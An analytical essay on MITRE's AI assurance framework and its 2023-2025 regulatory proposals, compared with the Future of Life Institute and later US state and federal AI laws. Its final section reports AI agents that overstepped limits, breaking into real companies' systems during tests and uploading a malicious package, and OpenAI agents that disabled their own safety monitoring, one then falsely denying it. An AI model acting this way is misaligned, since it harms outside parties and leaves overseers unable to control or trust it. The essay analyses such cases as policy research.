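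In the framework's three phases, a team prepares for assurance, establishes it and maintains it after release. In the first, the team writes down claims about the system. In the second, it builds an assurance case for them, a written argument backed by evidence. For the hospital robot, one claim might be that it always records readings for the right patient, and the evidence would include tests of the identity checks. The system counts as assured only when the relevant stakeholders accept the case for its main claim. Until then, the team has to keep improving the system or the evidence.

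A single case also brings together specialists who usually work apart. In the paper's example, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanics. Both may approve the robot even though neither has tested whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously.

The protection the approval gives depends on who the stakeholders are and what they demand, and the framework specifies neither. It sets no acceptable level of risk and assigns no roles. Developers must set the rules by which stakeholders accept the case, with guidance from their own organisation, so a program could give the decision to people who already want the system. The Defense Department also buys and uses such systems, and one purpose of the framework is to get AI into use faster. Contract funds paid for part of the work. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs will need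 more detailed instructions before they can apply the framework.

MITRE still promotes independent testing as a way to increase adoption. In August 2026, MITRE (2026) quoted its chief executive, Mark Peters, as saying that independent testing and evaluation "are not barriers to adoption" but make adoption at scale possible. On its website, MITRE describes its AI Assurance & Discovery Lab as leading its assurance work and setting "the gold standard". Another page, *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*, offers the lab's help at any stage from an idea to a system already in use. Neither page reports how many systems the lab has tested or how often it has advised a client against release. Those figures would be the most direct evidence of how independent the lab is in practice.

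## What MITRE asked US policymakers to do in 2023 and 2024

MITRE's assurance procedure is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (June 2023), published a year before the procedure, proposed what the law should require and made 13 recommendations. Eris wrote it with Charles Clancy, Douglas Robbins, Lashon Booker and Katie Enos. MITRE returned to many of the recommendations in submissions to the government over the next two years, but by mid-2025 it had softened or dropped several.

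### Three categories of AI

The five authors argue that the risks of AI depend on the part it plays, so they divide its uses into three categories.

When AI is a component of a larger system, such as face recognition in a photo service, the main danger is a weakness in the AI itself. An attacker might corrupt its training data or show it an image designed to fool it. To address this, MITRE mainly recommended strengthening each industry's existing rules.

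AI that augments people's abilities also augments those of criminals, such as hackers who use a language model to find software flaws or write convincing phishing emails. The main remedy for such misuse is to punish the people responsible, using records of how they used the AI as evidence.

When AI acts on its own, it breaks a goal into tasks and carries them out with little supervision. One of MITRE's examples is Chaos-GPT, a version of the agent program Auto-GPT that someone had told to exterminate humanity. MITRE recommended better protection of critical infrastructure and safe conditions for research on this category of AI.

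The categories describe uses rather than products, so they suit a cancer detector, which has one job, better than a general-purpose language model. The same language model could run a bank's help desk, assist a fraudster and operate as an agent, so its developer can't know in advance which remedy will apply.

The authors thought malicious people using AI were a more likely near-term danger than AI with bad intentions of its own. They argued that the same defences work against both, because an AI agent has to break into a power station's computers in much the same way as a human hacker does. In a version of the paper for Federal Times, Clancy wrote that an AI might accidentally set itself a dangerous sub-goal, but judged it at least as likely that a malicious person would supply one.

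### What the law would require

MITRE asked that any AI regulation require an assurance case before a system goes into use. It took the idea from safety-critical software, where engineers have found that good tests and standards aren't enough without an argument that ties the results together. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the case might include the claim that the program finds collapsed lungs in adults as reliably as a radiologist, on images from three named scanners. Trial results would be the evidence, and the argument would explain why those results should hold in the hospitals that buy the program. The case might also describe how the program detects images outside those limits, such as a child's X-ray, and alerts staff.

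The authors don't specify who has to accept the argument, and neither does the 2025 framework. If a company can write a case and file it away, the requirement adds little beyond paperwork.

They also ask regulated industries to plan how they will apply the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, or to identify another method if they find it inadequate. These plans would help show where binding rules are needed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had already raised a good objection to relying on the framework. Its *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) pointed out that the framework lets organisations simply "accept" risks they create for society. A lender could decide that some rate of wrongly refused loans is acceptable, although the applicants bear the cost. An industry plan doesn't solve this unless a regulator can reject it.

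For AI that augments people, the main legal duty MITRE proposed was auditability. If someone uses a language model to write 10,000 scam emails, records of that person's instructions could help a prosecutor prove intent. MITRE wanted penalties to rise with the harm done and the law to distinguish deliberate misuse from "AI accidents". It considered stopping AI from augmenting people neither feasible nor desirable, since the same kind of help lets a pathologist find more cancers.

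Records help only after the harm is done, and the paper acknowledges that some users may stay anonymous anyway. A person who runs an openly available model on a private computer can also turn the records off. Companies would have to store evidence about millions of other users who have done nothing wrong, and the paper doesn't propose how long to keep it or who may read it.

Because punishment comes late, they also want companies to let "an objective third party and/or the public" watch for misuse in near real time. They compare this to SQUINT, a MITRE browser plugin and phone app that helped the public report false claims about COVID-19. This differs from independent testing because the outsiders would look for people misusing a product, such as a network of accounts spreading election lies, and would not assess whether the company had built it safely.

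Information sharing is the recommendation closest to MITRE's existing work. The recommendation cites the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, in which the Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry pool safety data. MITRE (2023) gave its own part in that programme as an example of a trusted third party, which holds data that the participants can't share widely. Under an equivalent for AI, a hospital could report that its X-ray program failed after an update, without having its name published, so that other hospitals could check theirs. MITRE would be an obvious candidate to operate such a scheme, so it has an interest in the proposal. It also has relevant experience, including running ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems.

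Finally, MITRE asked for more federal funding for AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The work would begin with a common vocabulary and framework. Officials who fund AI research could then check proposals against alignment principles, much as they check research on human subjects.

### The disagreement with the Future of Life Institute

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on the riskiest AI experiments. Its April brief added seven proposals for governments. The MITRE authors list all seven before giving their own proposals.

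| Future of Life Institute's proposal | Closest position in MITRE's June 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Independent audits and certification before high-risk systems go into use | Assurance cases before use, with no required outside auditor |
| Access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment | Rejected |
| National AI agencies | Rejected in favour of existing regulators |
| Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI | Penalties for people who use AI to cause harm |
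| Measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models | No equivalent |
| More funding for technical safety research | More funding for alignment research |
| Standards for identifying AI-generated content | Funding for research on detecting fake content |

MITRE argues that a single national AI regulator would duplicate the work of many others, because AI will soon be part of most technology. The Food and Drug Administration already regulates software used as a medical device and knows far more about hospitals than a new agency would. MITRE accepts that existing regulators need more AI expertise. The Future of Life Institute argues that a dedicated agency would concentrate scarce expertise and avoid a patchwork of rules. MITRE has the better case for medical devices, but its approach leaves nobody clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before a bank or a hospital builds something with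 it.

The authors' technical argument against limits on computing power is weaker. They argue that new methods reduce the need for it, and cite LoRA, a technique for adapting an existing model. Part of a language model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves these unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, whose product it adds to the original. If the thin grids are 8 numbers wide, it trains only:

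8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

That is 1/256 as many numbers, but somebody must already have trained the original 16.8 million. Limits on computing power therefore wouldn't stop people from adapting a released model, but they could slow the training of new, more powerful ones, which is what the Future of Life Institute wanted to control. The MITRE paper notes that training a large language model from scratch costs millions of dollars.

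Their argument about enforcement is stronger. They argue that if the United States limited computing power and its rivals did not, the rivals would gain. They also say a worldwide regime might need military force behind it, but their source for this is an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute's brief makes the much milder proposal that governments monitor data centers in their own territory and make chip suppliers check their customers.

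The authors also oppose limits on research towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They expect that such limits would sacrifice large benefits and be impractical to apply worldwide. But they want research on autonomous AI to take place in safe environments under "regulated guidelines", similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Biosafety rules bar laboratories without the right containment from doing some experiments, so the authors accept conditions on the research but object to stopping it.

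### How the agenda changed

MITRE's July 2023 response to the White House science office dealt mostly with other subjects, such as collaboration, equity, cybersecurity and national security. In a short opening passage on slow adoption, MITRE again argued for sector regulators and the NIST framework, but now wrote only that assurance cases "can be instituted". MITRE did not mention auditability or alignment, but this is little evidence that its views had changed, because it had said it would not repeat advice from its earlier submissions.

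In its response, MITRE also asked for protection for organisations that follow a sound decision process, even if the AI then causes harm, as it had suggested to the NTIA a month earlier. Without this protection, a hospital might refuse a useful robot for fear of being blamed for the robot's rare mistakes. But if the protection covers lawsuits, an injured patient could lose compensation because the hospital had filled in the right documents. Such protection would also weaken the financial pressure that the Future of Life Institute wanted liability to create.

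On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. MITRE (2023) welcomed the order that December, and in February 2024 advised NIST on how to carry out its part of the order. MITRE (2024) recommended testing AI where people will use it, attacking it to find weaknesses, and sharing reports of incidents, which it defined to include unintended behaviour that no attacker caused. It also recommended logs, mainly to find faults and improve performance, whereas the logs in the June 2023 paper were meant to expose misuse.

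In its February response, MITRE was more doubtful about technical safeguards. It warned that people could easily get around watermarks and detectors for AI-generated content. It also warned that changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, permanently compromises its built-in safety measures. That makes leaked and openly released models more of a problem, though MITRE did not ask NIST to restrict them.

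MITRE made its most ambitious requests in *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation*, a July 2024 memo for whoever won that year's presidential election. It asked the new president to order auditability within six months and to make developers disclose their training data and the foundation models they had built on. It also proposed a national AI center of excellence to coordinate sector regulators, and a network of assurance laboratories modelled on MITRE's own. The center would partly address the concern about patchwork regulation, but MITRE did not propose giving it power over companies.

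An executive order was a weak basis for such duties. A president can use one to direct federal agencies and set terms for government purchases, but normally needs authority from Congress to impose a general duty on private companies. The next president can also revoke the order, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025, GovTech reported. Trump also called for an AI Action Plan meant to keep the United States in the lead.

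MITRE changed its emphasis too. In its March 2025 advice on the plan, MITRE (2025) recommended "lean, practical processes with minimal federal footprint". It still favoured auditability, but through standards and practices instead of a legal requirement. Eris co-wrote MITRE's next response, on the government's plan for AI research. MITRE completed this response in May and posted it in June. In *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*, Garris, Robbins and colleagues ask for federal laboratories to develop advanced AI with industry, and for research on assurance.

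| Proposal | June 2023 paper | July 2024 memo | 2025 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by sector regulators | Yes | Yes, with a national center to coordinate | Yes |
| Assurance document | Assurance case, required before use | AI assurance plan, required | No requirement; research on assurance methods |
| Auditability | Required by regulation | Required by executive order | Standards and practices |
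| Information sharing | Trusted sharing, with aviation as a guide | Support for a new AI sharing center | Sharing centers, mainly for attacks and other threats |
| Alignment research | More federal funding | More federal funding | No request in the research-plan response |

The missing request for alignment funding is the most telling change, because a plan for federal research is where one would expect a request for research money. The lack of an auditability requirement proves little, since such a plan isn't an obvious place to propose legal duties. MITRE (2025) did ask for tests that would give early warning of advances in AI's "capacity for autonomous effects", but partly to help the United States outpace its adversaries. MITRE didn't explain why it left out alignment funding. It may have adapted its advice to an administration more interested in competition than in safety, or it may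 have thought that assurance research covered the subject.

### What governments did

After the AI Action Plan, Trump signed another order in December 2025 establishing a national policy framework for AI, according to BABL AI's *MITRE Releases AI Security and Safety Framework for Incoming Administration*. The voluntary testing agreement followed in September 2026. MITRE's proposed executive order on auditability is not among these measures.

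Members of Congress have considered stronger rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

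The part of the draft closest to MITRE's agenda would extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A Senate draft went further than MITRE had. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care and the government to be able to block unsafe models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still described a federal standard in December as only a possibility after the midterm elections.

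In the meantime, states have begun regulating the developers of the most powerful models directly. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's law will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

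These laws cover the general-purpose models that sector regulators may not reach. They are closer to the Future of Life Institute's approach than to MITRE's, although an annual audit doesn't by itself delay a release as certification would. MITRE had discouraged rules aimed only at big technology companies, because open-source AI gives smaller companies access to similar tools. For example, a small company that adapts a powerful open model would fall below New York's revenue threshold.

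Compulsory reporting also differs from the confidential sharing that MITRE proposed. A strength of MITRE's approach is that people may describe near misses more frankly if nobody will punish them for it, but a voluntary scheme can miss the companies with the most to hide. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). A reporting deadline would have been more useful in that case than a voluntary scheme.

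### Do the 2026 agent incidents fit?

Several AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases involving Anthropic's Claude models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026).

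These cases belong in MITRE's category of AI that acts on its own, but they don't match the dangers MITRE described there, which were a person giving an agent a malicious goal or an agent developing a harmful goal itself. In the Anthropic cases, the testers had a legitimate purpose and the models kept to their assigned task. The cases better fit MITRE's warning, in its comments on AI as a component, that accidents in complex software come more often from parts interacting badly than from a single part failing. Here, a faulty network setting combined with a model that ignored signs of its mistake.

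Their forecast still holds, because it concerned AI with bad intentions and Anthropic found recklessness. People have also continued to use AI for harm, as the authors expected. The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026) that OpenAI had banned accounts behind two such campaigns. But ranking the dangers by intent meant reckless agents got little attention, and knowing that an agent meant no harm is little help to a company whose systems it has entered.

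The proposed remedies are sounder than the scenarios. Stronger defences help against an intruder whatever its motives, and laboratory rules modelled on biosafety address the actual failure, which was poor containment. MITRE repeated the biosafety idea in its July 2024 memo. In its 2025 research-plan response, however, the security measures are mostly meant to keep foreign spies and hackers out of American laboratories, not to keep an AI agent in. MITRE's March 2025 advice similarly proposed a national plan for attacks on American AI and attacks by adversaries using AI, which would not cover an American company's agent that escapes a test.

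Auditability would be useful in these cases too, even with nobody to prosecute, because investigators need to reconstruct what an agent did. The records would have to be kept out of the agent's reach. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).
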